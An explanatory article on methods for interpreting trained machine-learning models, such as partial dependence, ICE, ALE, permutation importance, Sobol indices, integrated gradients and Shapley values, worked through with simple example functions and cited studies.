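# Three ways to interpret a trained machine-learning model: varying its inputs, reading its parameters and searching for prototypes

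## What a trained model is, and three ways to interpret it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. The trained model turns each new input into an output. For example, it might name the object in a photograph or predict a drug's effect from the gene activity of a tumour. Interpreting a trained model means working out, in terms a person can follow, what the function does or how it calculates its output. This takes effort because engineers choose the training procedure but not the resulting numbers, and a large model can have billions of them.

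The three broad ways to interpret a trained model are to vary its inputs and watch the outputs, to read its stored numbers, and to look for inputs that best represent what it has learned. All three apply to a formula with two variables as well as to a large neural network, and the formula makes it easier to see where they agree and differ.

### The learned mapping and its parameters

Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, writes a neural network as f(x; θ), a function that depends on parameters. The same notation fits other kinds of model. The input x is a list of numbers, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and each entry is an input feature. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for all the parameters together. Once training stops, θ no longer changes, so f is one definite function of x, called the learned mapping.

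In the most common kind of training, the data pair each input with a correct output y. A loss function adds up the model's errors over the data, for instance the squares (f(x; θ) − y)². The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the slopes and repeats. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* that the solution is usually hard to reproduce, because the starting values are random and the loss of a neural network has several low points where the process can settle.

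A neural network builds its mapping out of many small calculations. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result a is the unit's activation, which the next layer of units takes as input. Weights and biases are parameters, which are stored in a file and stay the same for every input. Activations exist only while the model processes an input, and they vary with that input.

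Gradients are also useful after training, when θ is fixed. The slopes ∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂ and so on measure how fast the output changes as each input feature changes, so they describe the learned mapping near one input. Interpretation mostly relies on these slopes, rather than the slopes of the loss with respect to the parameters that are used in training.

The word "feature" can confuse newcomers because it has two meanings. An input feature is one of the numbers that go into the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, uses "feature" to mean a structure among the activations that corresponds to some concept.

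### Responses, stored numbers and representative inputs

Input-output probing means choosing or changing inputs and describing how the outputs respond. Parameter inspection means drawing conclusions from the values and arrangement of the stored parameters, and in its pure form does not require running the model. Prototype search produces an input that represents a class, an output or an internal unit. The prototype may be a real example from a dataset, or an optimiser may compute it by adjusting an input until the chosen output is as high as possible (activation maximisation). Other authors divide the field differently. Barez and colleagues, for example, separate behavioural study from mechanistic study, which covers both activations and parameters.

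The three categories need different levels of access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual levels. With black-box access, a person can submit inputs of their own design and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as some activations or the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box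 access.

Input-output probing needs only black-box access. Two queries close together are enough to approximate a slope as (f(x + h) − f(x))/h, although exact gradients need deeper access. Parameter inspection needs both the parameters and the architecture, because one can't interpret a stored number without knowing what it multiplies.

The access needed for prototype search depends on the target and the method. An analyst can search for a high-scoring input through queries alone, but gradients make the search far more efficient. Finding a prototype for an internal unit requires access to that unit's activation, and choosing a prototype from real examples requires a dataset. Access to the training data is a separate kind of permission, which Casper and colleagues classify as "outside-the-box" access, together with documentation and source code.

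"Probing" has at least three meanings in this literature. In research on language models, it usually means training a second model, called a probing classifier, to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the first model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry that information, but this doesn't show how the output responds to a change of input, which is what input-output probing studies. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (2016) uses the word in its everyday sense, where a user "probes" a model by making up an input and looking at the output. In biology, Samal, Loers and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and challenges in interpretable deep learning for drug sensitivity prediction*, use "probing" for studying a network's weights, gradients and internal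 outputs, and "perturbing" for removing an input feature.

### One prediction or many, the model or the world

A description can concern a single prediction or the model's overall behaviour. Samal and colleagues distinguish three levels for models that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs. A local interpretation covers one cell line with one drug, a semi-global one covers all cell lines with one drug, and a global one covers all cell lines with all drugs. Slopes at one input describe the model locally. A weight takes part in every prediction, but its effect on any particular one can depend on the rest of the network. Combining local results does not automatically give a global one. Roscher and colleagues note that the ranking of relevant variables can change from case to case, and that this variation may be the important fact about the model.

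Prototypes are more global than local, since one input stands for a whole class. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) try to make them local by adding a term to the search that pulls the prototype towards a reference input, such as one patient's record. As the pull gets stronger, the prototype converges on the reference and stops being informative. They argue that it then makes more sense to ask which features of the record led to the output.

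Interpretations also differ in whether they aim to understand the model or the world that supplied its data. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) calls the first goal audit and the second scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, and may care how it behaves on combinations of features that never occur in reality. A scientist wants to learn from the model and has little use for such combinations. Freiesleben and colleagues think audit has to come first, because a scientist needs grounds for trusting the model before drawing conclusions from it.

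Their worked example concerns pupils in Portuguese schools. A linear model predicts the mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, as

10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade)

Both parameters of the linear model have a meaning outside it. The model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese, and adds 0.77 for each extra point in Portuguese. A three-layer neural network reduces the mean squared error on unseen pupils from 16.0 to 8.9, though part of this improvement comes from using all the recorded attributes, while the linear model uses only one. But no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about pupils. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on the other parameters.

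Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat the network as a whole. To relate the two subjects, they average its predictions over pupils who share the same Portuguese grade. The result is an association, and reading it as cause and effect would require further assumptions. Roscher and colleagues add that an interpretation becomes an explanation only with knowledge of the field, which the algorithm does not supply.

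### A linear function, where the categories agree

Suppose the learned mapping is f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. Input-output probing can start with three queries: f(0, 0) = 1, f(1, 0) = 4 and f(0, 1) = −1. Raising x₁ by one adds 3 to the output, and raising x₂ by one subtracts 2. Because the function is linear, its slopes are (3, −2) everywhere. Someone who already knows that it is linear can work out the whole function from these three queries.

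Parameter inspection gives the same answer at once. The stored weights are 3 and −2, and the bias is 1.

Prototype search needs a restriction on the inputs, because the output grows without limit as x₁ rises and x₂ falls. A common choice is to consider only inputs of length one, those with x₁² + x₂² = 1. Among these, the output is highest in the direction of the weights, which is also the direction of the slopes. Dividing (3, −2) by its length, √13 ≈ 3.61, gives the prototype (0.83, −0.55), with an output of about 4.61. The function 6x₁ − 4x₂ has the same prototype, so the prototype alone determines the ratio of the weights but not their size or the bias.

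### A product, where they separate

Now suppose the model has learned f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂. The three queries that determined the linear model all return 0. An analyst who starts at (0, 0) and changes one feature at a time will see no change in the output, and could conclude that the model ignores its inputs.

This is because the slopes are (x₂, x₁), so raising x₁ by one unit changes the output by x₂. At the input (2, 5), the slopes are 5 and 2. At (2, −5), they are −5 and 2, so raising x₁ lowers the output. Each pair of slopes is correct at its own input, but no single pair describes the whole mapping.

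Prototype search has a different problem, which is that it can miss some of the inputs that produce the highest output. Among inputs of length one, the highest output is 0.5, and two opposite inputs reach it: (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71). A search that climbs from a starting point where both features are positive will find only (0.71, 0.71). This suggests that the output is high when both features are high, but it is equally high when both are negative. Averaging the two prototypes gives a worse result, (0, 0), where the output is 0. Montavon and colleagues note more generally that a single prototype may fail to represent a class when high outputs occur in several separate regions.

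As for the parameters, an ordinary network has no weight that means "multiply these two inputs", because its units only form weighted sums and bend them. It has to assemble the product from other pieces. One way uses the identity

x₁·x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

A network can multiply two numbers with two hidden units if each unit squares its weighted sum. One unit has weights (1, 1) and the other (1, −1), and the output is a quarter of the first activation minus a quarter of the second. For the input (2, 5), the weighted sums are 7 and −3, their squares are 49 and 9, and the output is (49 − 9)/4 = 10, the product of 2 and 5. Someone reading the weights sees a sum and a difference, and has to do some algebra to find the product.

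Training does produce such solutions. *KAN 2.0* (2024) describes a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, a design with learned one-variable functions on its connections, that was trained to multiply two numbers. The network used this identity, which the paper calls "far from obvious" from the diagram. In the earlier *KAN* (2024), a network of the same type computed the product through 2x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁² + x₂²). The two networks compute the same mapping with different parameters. That is harmless for a product, but Barez and colleagues are concerned with models that behave alike while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts, a difference that matters on untested inputs.

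A network doesn't need squaring units to multiply. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, prove that four hidden units with any smooth nonlinear function σ can approximate multiplication as closely as desired. Near a point where σ curves, σ(u) + σ(−u) is roughly a constant plus a multiple of u², because the odd terms cancel. One pair of units computes this for the sum of the two inputs and another for their difference. Subtracting the second pair's result from the first's removes the constants and leaves a multiple of the product. The approximation is best for small numbers, so the first layer shrinks the inputs and the output layer scales the result back up. If the first layer shrinks the inputs tenfold, the output weights must grow a hundredfold, so the size of a weight means little on its own.

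It is sometimes possible to combine weights into a form that lies closer to the mapping. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers that multiply two weighted sums together; a squaring unit is the special case where the two sums are equal. The weights behind one output then collapse into a single matrix with an entry for every pair of inputs. For x₁·x₂ the matrix is

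| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 |

and both identities above lead to it. Its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix only stretches or flips, are (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue ½ and (0.71, −0.71) with eigenvalue −½. They are the sum and the difference again. The eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue is also the best unit-length input, and the eigenvalue is the output there. Pearce and colleagues note that an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, since the layer squares the overlap between eigenvector and input, and this is why the product has two opposite prototypes.

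So here we can compute the prototypes from the weights without querying the model. This shortcut requires a quadratic function, but it also works for larger quadratic layers. When Pearce and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies handwritten digits, the leading positive eigenvector for each digit either highlighted a characteristic curve segment or resembled a typical image of the digit.

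## Varying inputs to describe a model's overall behaviour

Three queries were enough to work out a linear function of two features, but a flexible model with dozens of features needs thousands of queries and a way to summarise the predictions. *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on interpretability, describes a common scheme with four steps: sample cases from the data, change them, get the model's predictions for them, and aggregate the results. Some methods produce a curve showing how the prediction changes with a feature. Others produce one number per feature, which is useful for ranking features.

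### Partial dependence

Suppose a physician wants to know how a diabetes model responds to body mass index (BMI). An analyst takes the records of real patients, sets every BMI to 30, leaves the rest of each record alone, and averages the model's predictions. Perer, in *Data-Driven Healthcare*, illustrates this step with eight patients, of whom the model predicts that seven are sick. Repeating the step for other BMI values gives a curve called the partial dependence, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced. For a feature x₁ and n cases, the formula is

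PD(x₁) = (1/n) · [f(x₁, case 1) + f(x₁, case 2) + … + f(x₁, case n)]

where "case 1" stands for the recorded values of all the other features in the first case. The curve tells an expert what the model would predict on average if every case had this value of x₁ and kept everything else.

If the learned mapping is a sum, g(x₁) + h(other features), the curve is g plus a constant. If it is a product, the curve is g multiplied by the average of h. *Greedy Function Approximation* concludes that the curve completely describes the feature's effect in both cases, but this is not true of the product when the average of h is zero.

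The product function x₁·x₂ shows this. Let x₂ be +1 or −1 with equal chance, whatever the value of x₁. Then

PD(x₁) = ½·x₁ + ½·(−x₁) = 0

The curve is flat because the increases and decreases cancel in the average, even though raising x₁ by one raises or lowers the output by one in every case.

### Individual conditional expectation

The remedy is to draw a separate curve for each case instead of averaging, as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) do in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. Each of their individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves shows the model's prediction as x₁ varies across its range and the case's other features stay fixed. The partial dependence is the average of these curves. For the product above, half of the ICE curves have slope +1 and the other half slope −1, so the plot looks like an X.

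ICE curves show whether a feature has the same effect on everyone. If the curves are parallel, it does. If they cross or diverge, the feature's effect depends on another feature, which is called an interaction. Differences in the curves' heights can hide an interaction, so Goldstein and colleagues also plot the curves' slopes and a centred version that subtracts from each curve its value at a common starting point.

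One example uses a clinical trial with 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The model used the treatment and 37 other variables to predict depression scores after 15 weeks. Its partial dependence on treatment was flat, which suggests that the choice of treatment makes no difference. But the ICE curves showed that switching a patient's treatment changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, almost 20% of the range in the data. Colouring the curves by marital status partly explained this variation, as the model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

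A flexible model can also fit interactions that are only noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 datasets in which treatment had the same effect on everyone, trained the same kind of model on each, and hid the plot from the real data among the 19 simulated plots. A viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. For the depression data, the real plot was easy to identify. In a similar test on the quality of white wine, the evidence for an interaction was much weaker.

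*VINE* (2019) points out that ICE plots become hard to read with thousands of cases because the curves cover each other. *PDPilot*, an interactive tool, deals with this by ranking and filtering the plots and clustering similar curves. *VINE* also notes that ICE curves share the other weaknesses of partial dependence, the most serious of which concerns correlated features.

### Why correlated features are a problem

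In the wine data, the model's predicted score for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased, then climbed. Goldstein and colleagues marked each wine's recorded pH on its curve, and the marks showed that no low-alcohol wines had a pH in the range where the score climbed. They attribute the climb to extrapolation from the high-alcohol wines.

When features are correlated, changing one while holding the others fixed creates combinations that rarely or never occur, such as an adult's height with a toddler's weight. These inputs are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike the data the model was trained on or will be used on. Training did not test the model's output on such inputs, so the output depends on how that type of model extrapolates beyond its data.

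Suppose the model is again the product x₁·x₂, and that x₁ = x₂ in every real case, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. To find the partial dependence at a given x₁, the analyst pairs that value with every recorded value of x₂, although almost all of these pairs are impossible. The average of x₂ is 0.5, so the partial dependence is the straight line 0.5·x₁, which gives 0.1 at x₁ = 0.2. The output for real cases instead follows the parabola x₁².

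One could instead average the predictions only over real cases with x₁ close to 0.2, as Freiesleben and colleagues did for pupils with the same Portuguese grade. This gives the parabola x₁², but it mixes the effects of the two features. If the model computed f = x₂, which does not depend on x₁, this average would still rise with x₁ because x₂ rises with x₁. *Greedy Function Approximation* rejects conditional averaging for this reason.

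### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, solves both problems by averaging changes in the output over nearby real cases. The method, accumulated local effects (ALE), has four steps:

1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, compute the output with x₁ at the upper edge and at the lower edge, keeping the other features as recorded, and subtract.
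3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x₁, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

With very narrow intervals, the differences become slopes and the sum becomes an integral:

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z] dz − constant

where E[… | x₁ = z] is the average over cases with x₁ equal to z, and z runs from the lowest value up to x₁. The curve tells an expert how the prediction changes as x₁ rises, for the kind of cases that actually have x₁ near each value. If f = x₂, every difference is zero and the curve is flat, as it should be.

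For the product with x₁ = x₂, five intervals are enough to see the calculation:

| Interval of x₁ | Average x₂ in the interval | Average difference in output | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Each difference is the interval width, 0.2, multiplied by the average x₂. The running total at the upper edge of each interval is x₁²/2, so the ALE curve is x₁²/2 up to a constant. The curve for x₂ has the same form, and the two add up to x₁², the output for real cases.

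Apley tested ALE on 200 points close to the line x₁ = x₂, where the correct output was x₁ + x₂². A regression tree trained on these points gave outputs that were much too high in the empty corner with low x₁ and high x₂. Partial dependence includes that corner in its average, so its curve for x₁ was too high where x₁ was low. The ALE curves stayed close to the true straight line and parabola. In 50 repetitions with neural networks and noisy data, ALE was close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

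ALE also needs less computation. For a dataset of n observations, a partial dependence curve with K points needs K·n evaluations of the model, while an ALE curve needs 2n however many intervals it has. On census data for 30,162 people, with a model predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds on a laptop and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. The two methods gave nearly identical curves, so correlated features don't always visibly distort partial dependence. In both, the predicted chance of a high income peaked at around age 50.

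However, ALE is harder to interpret, and the analyst must choose the intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses 20 intervals to plot the effects of continuous features on predicted survival. ALE also averages over cases, so it does not fix the first problem. When x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the positive and negative differences cancel within every interval, and the curve is flat.

Apley's method also has a plot for the interaction between two features, which is easy to misread because it leaves out their separate effects. In the census example, this plot falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as their working week rises from 35 to 80 hours. Adding back the separate effect of hours gives a rise of about 0.6 (in log-odds, the scale on which this model adds up its evidence), so longer hours raise their predicted chance of a high income, even though the interaction plot alone seems to show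 the opposite.

ALE reduces extrapolation but doesn't remove it, because step 2 still moves each case to the edges of its interval. If x₁ and x₂ are exactly equal, even a tiny move creates an impossible pair. The functions x₁·x₂, x₁² and x₂² then have the same value on every real case, yet their ALE curves for x₁ are x₁²/2, x₁² and a flat line. Each curve describes its own function correctly, but the data provide no basis for choosing among the functions.

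### Permutation importance

With hundreds of features there are too many curves to read, so analysts often rank the features first. The usual way is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees. The analyst shuffles the values of one feature among the cases, which breaks its link to the correct answers, and measures how much the model's error grows. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio that they call model reliance:

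reliance on x₁ = (average loss with x₁ shuffled) / (average loss on the original data)

A ratio of 1 means that shuffling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The ratio shows how much the model's accuracy depends on the feature, which can help an expert decide what to measure precisely. Calculating it requires the correct answers as well as the model's outputs, and it doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

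Permutation importance detects the effect that partial dependence missed. Let x₂ again be +1 or −1, let x₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the correct answers equal x₁·x₂ plus noise with variance 0.1. The model's mean squared error is 0.1. Shuffling x₁ adds twice the variance of x₁, or 0.67, which raises the error to 0.77, so the reliance is about 7.7.

Correlated features are a problem here too, because shuffling creates impossible combinations. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version, which shuffles x₁ only among cases with the same values of the other features. It measures how much the model depends on information that only x₁ supplies. Their example is a model that predicts promotion from age and wealth, which tend to rise together.

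The two versions can disagree. If x₁ = x₂ and the model computes their product, ordinary shuffling increases the error for both features, but conditional shuffling changes nothing, so it gives both features a reliance of 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that these two types of measure often give very different results when features are highly correlated, and proposes an ALE-based measure instead.

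Conditional shuffling is also hard to carry out because few cases match exactly when there are many features or continuous values. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting x₁ from the other features and shuffling only the prediction errors. This works if the errors have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features, which is a substantial assumption.

### Variance-based sensitivity indices

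Engineers and scientists who work with simulations often use another kind of number, the variance-based sensitivity index (or Sobol index). It measures how much of the variation in the output comes from each feature, and does not need correct answers. There are two main versions:

first-order index of x₁ = Var(E[f | x₁]) / Var(f)

total index of x₁ = E[Var(f | all other features)] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that x₁ explains by itself. The total index is the share that remains, on average, once all the other features are known, so it includes interactions. An expert can use the first-order index to decide which feature's value to determine to reduce uncertainty most, and the total index to find features that can safely be held constant.

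Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The variance of x₁·x₂ is 7/144. For a given x₁, the average output is x₁/2, which has a variance of 3/144, so the first-order index is 3/7, or 43%. The index for x₂ is the same, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 14%. The total index of each feature is therefore 57%. In the example where x₂ is +1 or −1, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 100%. The difference between the first-order and total indices shows an interaction that was not visible in the flat curve.

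These percentages come from splitting the function into a constant, a separate effect for each feature, and interactions. *Greedy Function Approximation* uses the same kind of split to describe how complicated a model needs to be. Friedman predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the other chemicals in them and their geological setting. A model limited to separate effects had a relative error of 0.58, and also allowing interactions between pairs of features reduced it to 0.48.

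If the features are independent, the variances of the parts add up to the total variance. If the features are correlated, the variances generally don't add up, and it is unclear how to divide the total among the parts. Apley gives the example f = x₁ + x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are correlated, any decomposition that makes the two effects uncorrelated must give something other than x₁ and x₂. Some decompositions are designed for dependent features, but they require estimating the joint distribution of all the features and solving a large system of equations.

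### Equally accurate models can rely on different features

All of these methods describe one particular model, and another model with the same accuracy may rely on different features. In an extreme case, the functions x₁² and x₂² make identical predictions whenever x₁ = x₂, but the first relies only on x₁ and the second only on x₂. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

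Fisher and colleagues respond by measuring reliance across a set of good models. They choose a type of model, fit a reference model, and consider every model of that type whose loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than a fixed amount. The range from the lowest to the highest reliance in this set is called the model class reliance. If even the highest value is close to 1, no good model of that type relies much on the feature. If the range is wide, a ranking from one model could be due to chance in training.

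They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, but the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. Fisher and colleagues fitted flexible models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, rather than reoffending itself, using 3,373 defendants. Their set of good models had a loss at most about 10% above the reference. The results were:

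| Features shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Some good models therefore don't use race or sex, and shuffling these two features raises the loss by at most 56% in any good model. Every good model relies substantially on the other three features. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and possibly none.

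Applying the ranges to COMPAS itself requires assuming that at least one of the good models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Nobody can check this directly without access to COMPAS. A low reliance on race also does not make the score independent of race. Fisher and colleagues note that prior convictions for minor offences may act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups.

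*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) studied 7,214 defendants from the same county, but predicted whether they reoffended within two years. It also found good models that did not rely on race, among both logistic models and decision trees. Race tended to matter only in models where prior criminal history did not, so the two features were partly interchangeable. Separate ranges for each feature can't show this trade-off. The ranges are also difficult to calculate for some types of model, and Fisher and colleagues describe doing so for neural networks as an open problem.

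### Interactive tools

*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) presents Prospector, a tool that lets people explore a model's responses themselves, whereas most of these methods produce a fixed plot or number. Prospector displays partial dependence curves for the whole dataset and, for a single case, a slider for each feature. Moving a slider updates the prediction immediately, and the user can start from a real or fictional patient. In a demonstration by Perer, lowering a patient's BMI from 22 to 20 and glucose from 160 to 140 cuts the predicted risk of diabetes from 0.95 to 0.45. The patient's actual risk may not fall by as much, since the tool only shows how the model's prediction changes.

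Prospector can also sort the features by how much changing them would alter the prediction. The colour behind each slider shows the predicted risk at every value, and values known to be impossible appear in grey. If the user selects a grey value, the slider snaps back to the last possible value. Checking one feature at a time doesn't rule out combinations of values that never occur.

Five data scientists used Prospector for four months while working on models that predict the onset of diabetes from 4,000 patients' medical records. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* shows how a partial dependence curve in the tool can expose a fault in such a model. Predicted risk should rise with blood glucose, but the curve dipped at the average glucose level. A histogram below it showed that most patients had exactly this value. Many glucose measurements were missing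 and someone had filled the gaps with the average, so the model had learned to associate an average reading with patients whose glucose was unknown.

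## Explaining a single prediction from the model's responses

Partial dependence, permutation importance and the other methods above summarise many predictions, but a patient whom a model has classed as high-risk will want an explanation of that particular prediction. The most common kind is an attribution, a list of scores for each feature's share in the prediction. Another is a counterfactual explanation, a similar input for which the model would have made a different prediction.

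The product function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ is a good test of these methods because its behavior is completely known. At the input (2, 3) its output is 6. The methods below divide this 6 between the two features in several ways, all arithmetically correct.

### Occlusion and gradients

Occlusion replaces one feature with a reference value and records how far the output falls. The reference values together form the baseline, b = (b₁, b₂), and the score is

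occlusion score of x₁ = f(x₁, x₂) − f(b₁, x₂)

For an image, the analyst might cover a patch with grey or with a blurred copy. If a model multiplies two features and outputs 6, setting either feature to 0 makes the output 0, so each feature scores 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the output, because each feature gets full credit for an output that depends on both. As with partial dependence, explanations can mislead when they rely on inputs unlike the training data.

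The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in each feature instead of a large one. At (2, 3) the slopes are (3, 2), so a small rise in x₁ has more effect than an equal rise in x₂. Because a slope is a rate and not a share of the output, many analysts multiply each slope by the feature's value, a method called gradient times input. The results add up to the output for a linear function with no constant term. For the product, they are 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12, again more than the output of 6.

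Gradients also fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, although the output is 1 only because of x.

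### Why gradients count as input-output probing

Software usually computes gradients from the parameters by working backwards through the layers, but the gradients depend only on the learned mapping, and queries alone can approximate them. The two Kolmogorov-Arnold networks that multiplied numbers in different ways have the same slopes, up to small training errors. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get equal attributions.

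Some methods that resemble gradients can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Guided backpropagation also works backwards through the network, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) gives the same output as one that passes x straight through, and both have slope 1 everywhere. At x = −1, guided backpropagation gives the second network a score of 1. In the first network, the first ReLU is off and guided backpropagation discards the negative value that arrives at the second, so the score is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output back from layer to layer, can also treat equivalent networks differently. The scores from such methods depend on both the mapping and how the parameters arrange the calculation.

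### Integrated gradients

To avoid the problem of flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues average the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiply by the distance that each feature travels:

IG₁ = (x₁ − b₁) · ∫ ∂f/∂x₁ (b + α(x − b)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

For the product with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, 3α). The slope for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so its attribution is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The slope for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so its attribution is 1 × 3 = 3. The two attributions add up to the output, 6. In the flat example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution for x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole rise in the output. In practice, the computer replaces the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

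It is hard to check an attribution against the truth, since nobody has a list of correct scores. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argue from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Besides implementation invariance, they use these:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(b).
- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a score other than 0.
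- Dummy: a feature that the function ignores gets 0.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.

The gradient breaks sensitivity, as the flat example shows, but integrated gradients satisfy every condition on the list. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that, among methods that add up slopes along a single path, only the one that follows a straight line preserves symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely, one of which replaces symmetry with a stronger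 condition.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In attribution, the players are features. The analyst starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes in the prediction. The credit depends on the order in which the features are switched, so the method averages over all orders.

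For the product with baseline (0, 0), switching x₁ first takes the output from 0 to 0, and switching x₂ then takes it to 6. In this order x₂ gets everything, and in the other order x₁ does. The average is (3, 3). For d features the formula is

φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! · (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(J with j) − v(J) ]

where the sum runs over every set J of other features, |J| is the number of features in J, and v(J) is the output when the features in J have their actual values. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in J come before j.

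SHAP, the best-known version, averages over many baselines instead of using one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) analyse the common variant in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. In this variant, v(J) is the average output when the features outside J take values from the data. If the data were just (0, 0) and (1, 1), the SHAP values for the product at (2, 3) would be (2.5, 3).

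Once the analyst has chosen v, the Shapley values are the only division that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. This doesn't settle which method to use, because integrated gradients satisfy axioms with the same names. The two methods agree on the product but disagree on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line between them. Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

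They also point out that the method takes a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so evaluating even one order takes 10,000 calls to the model. Software therefore samples orders or groups pixels into patches.

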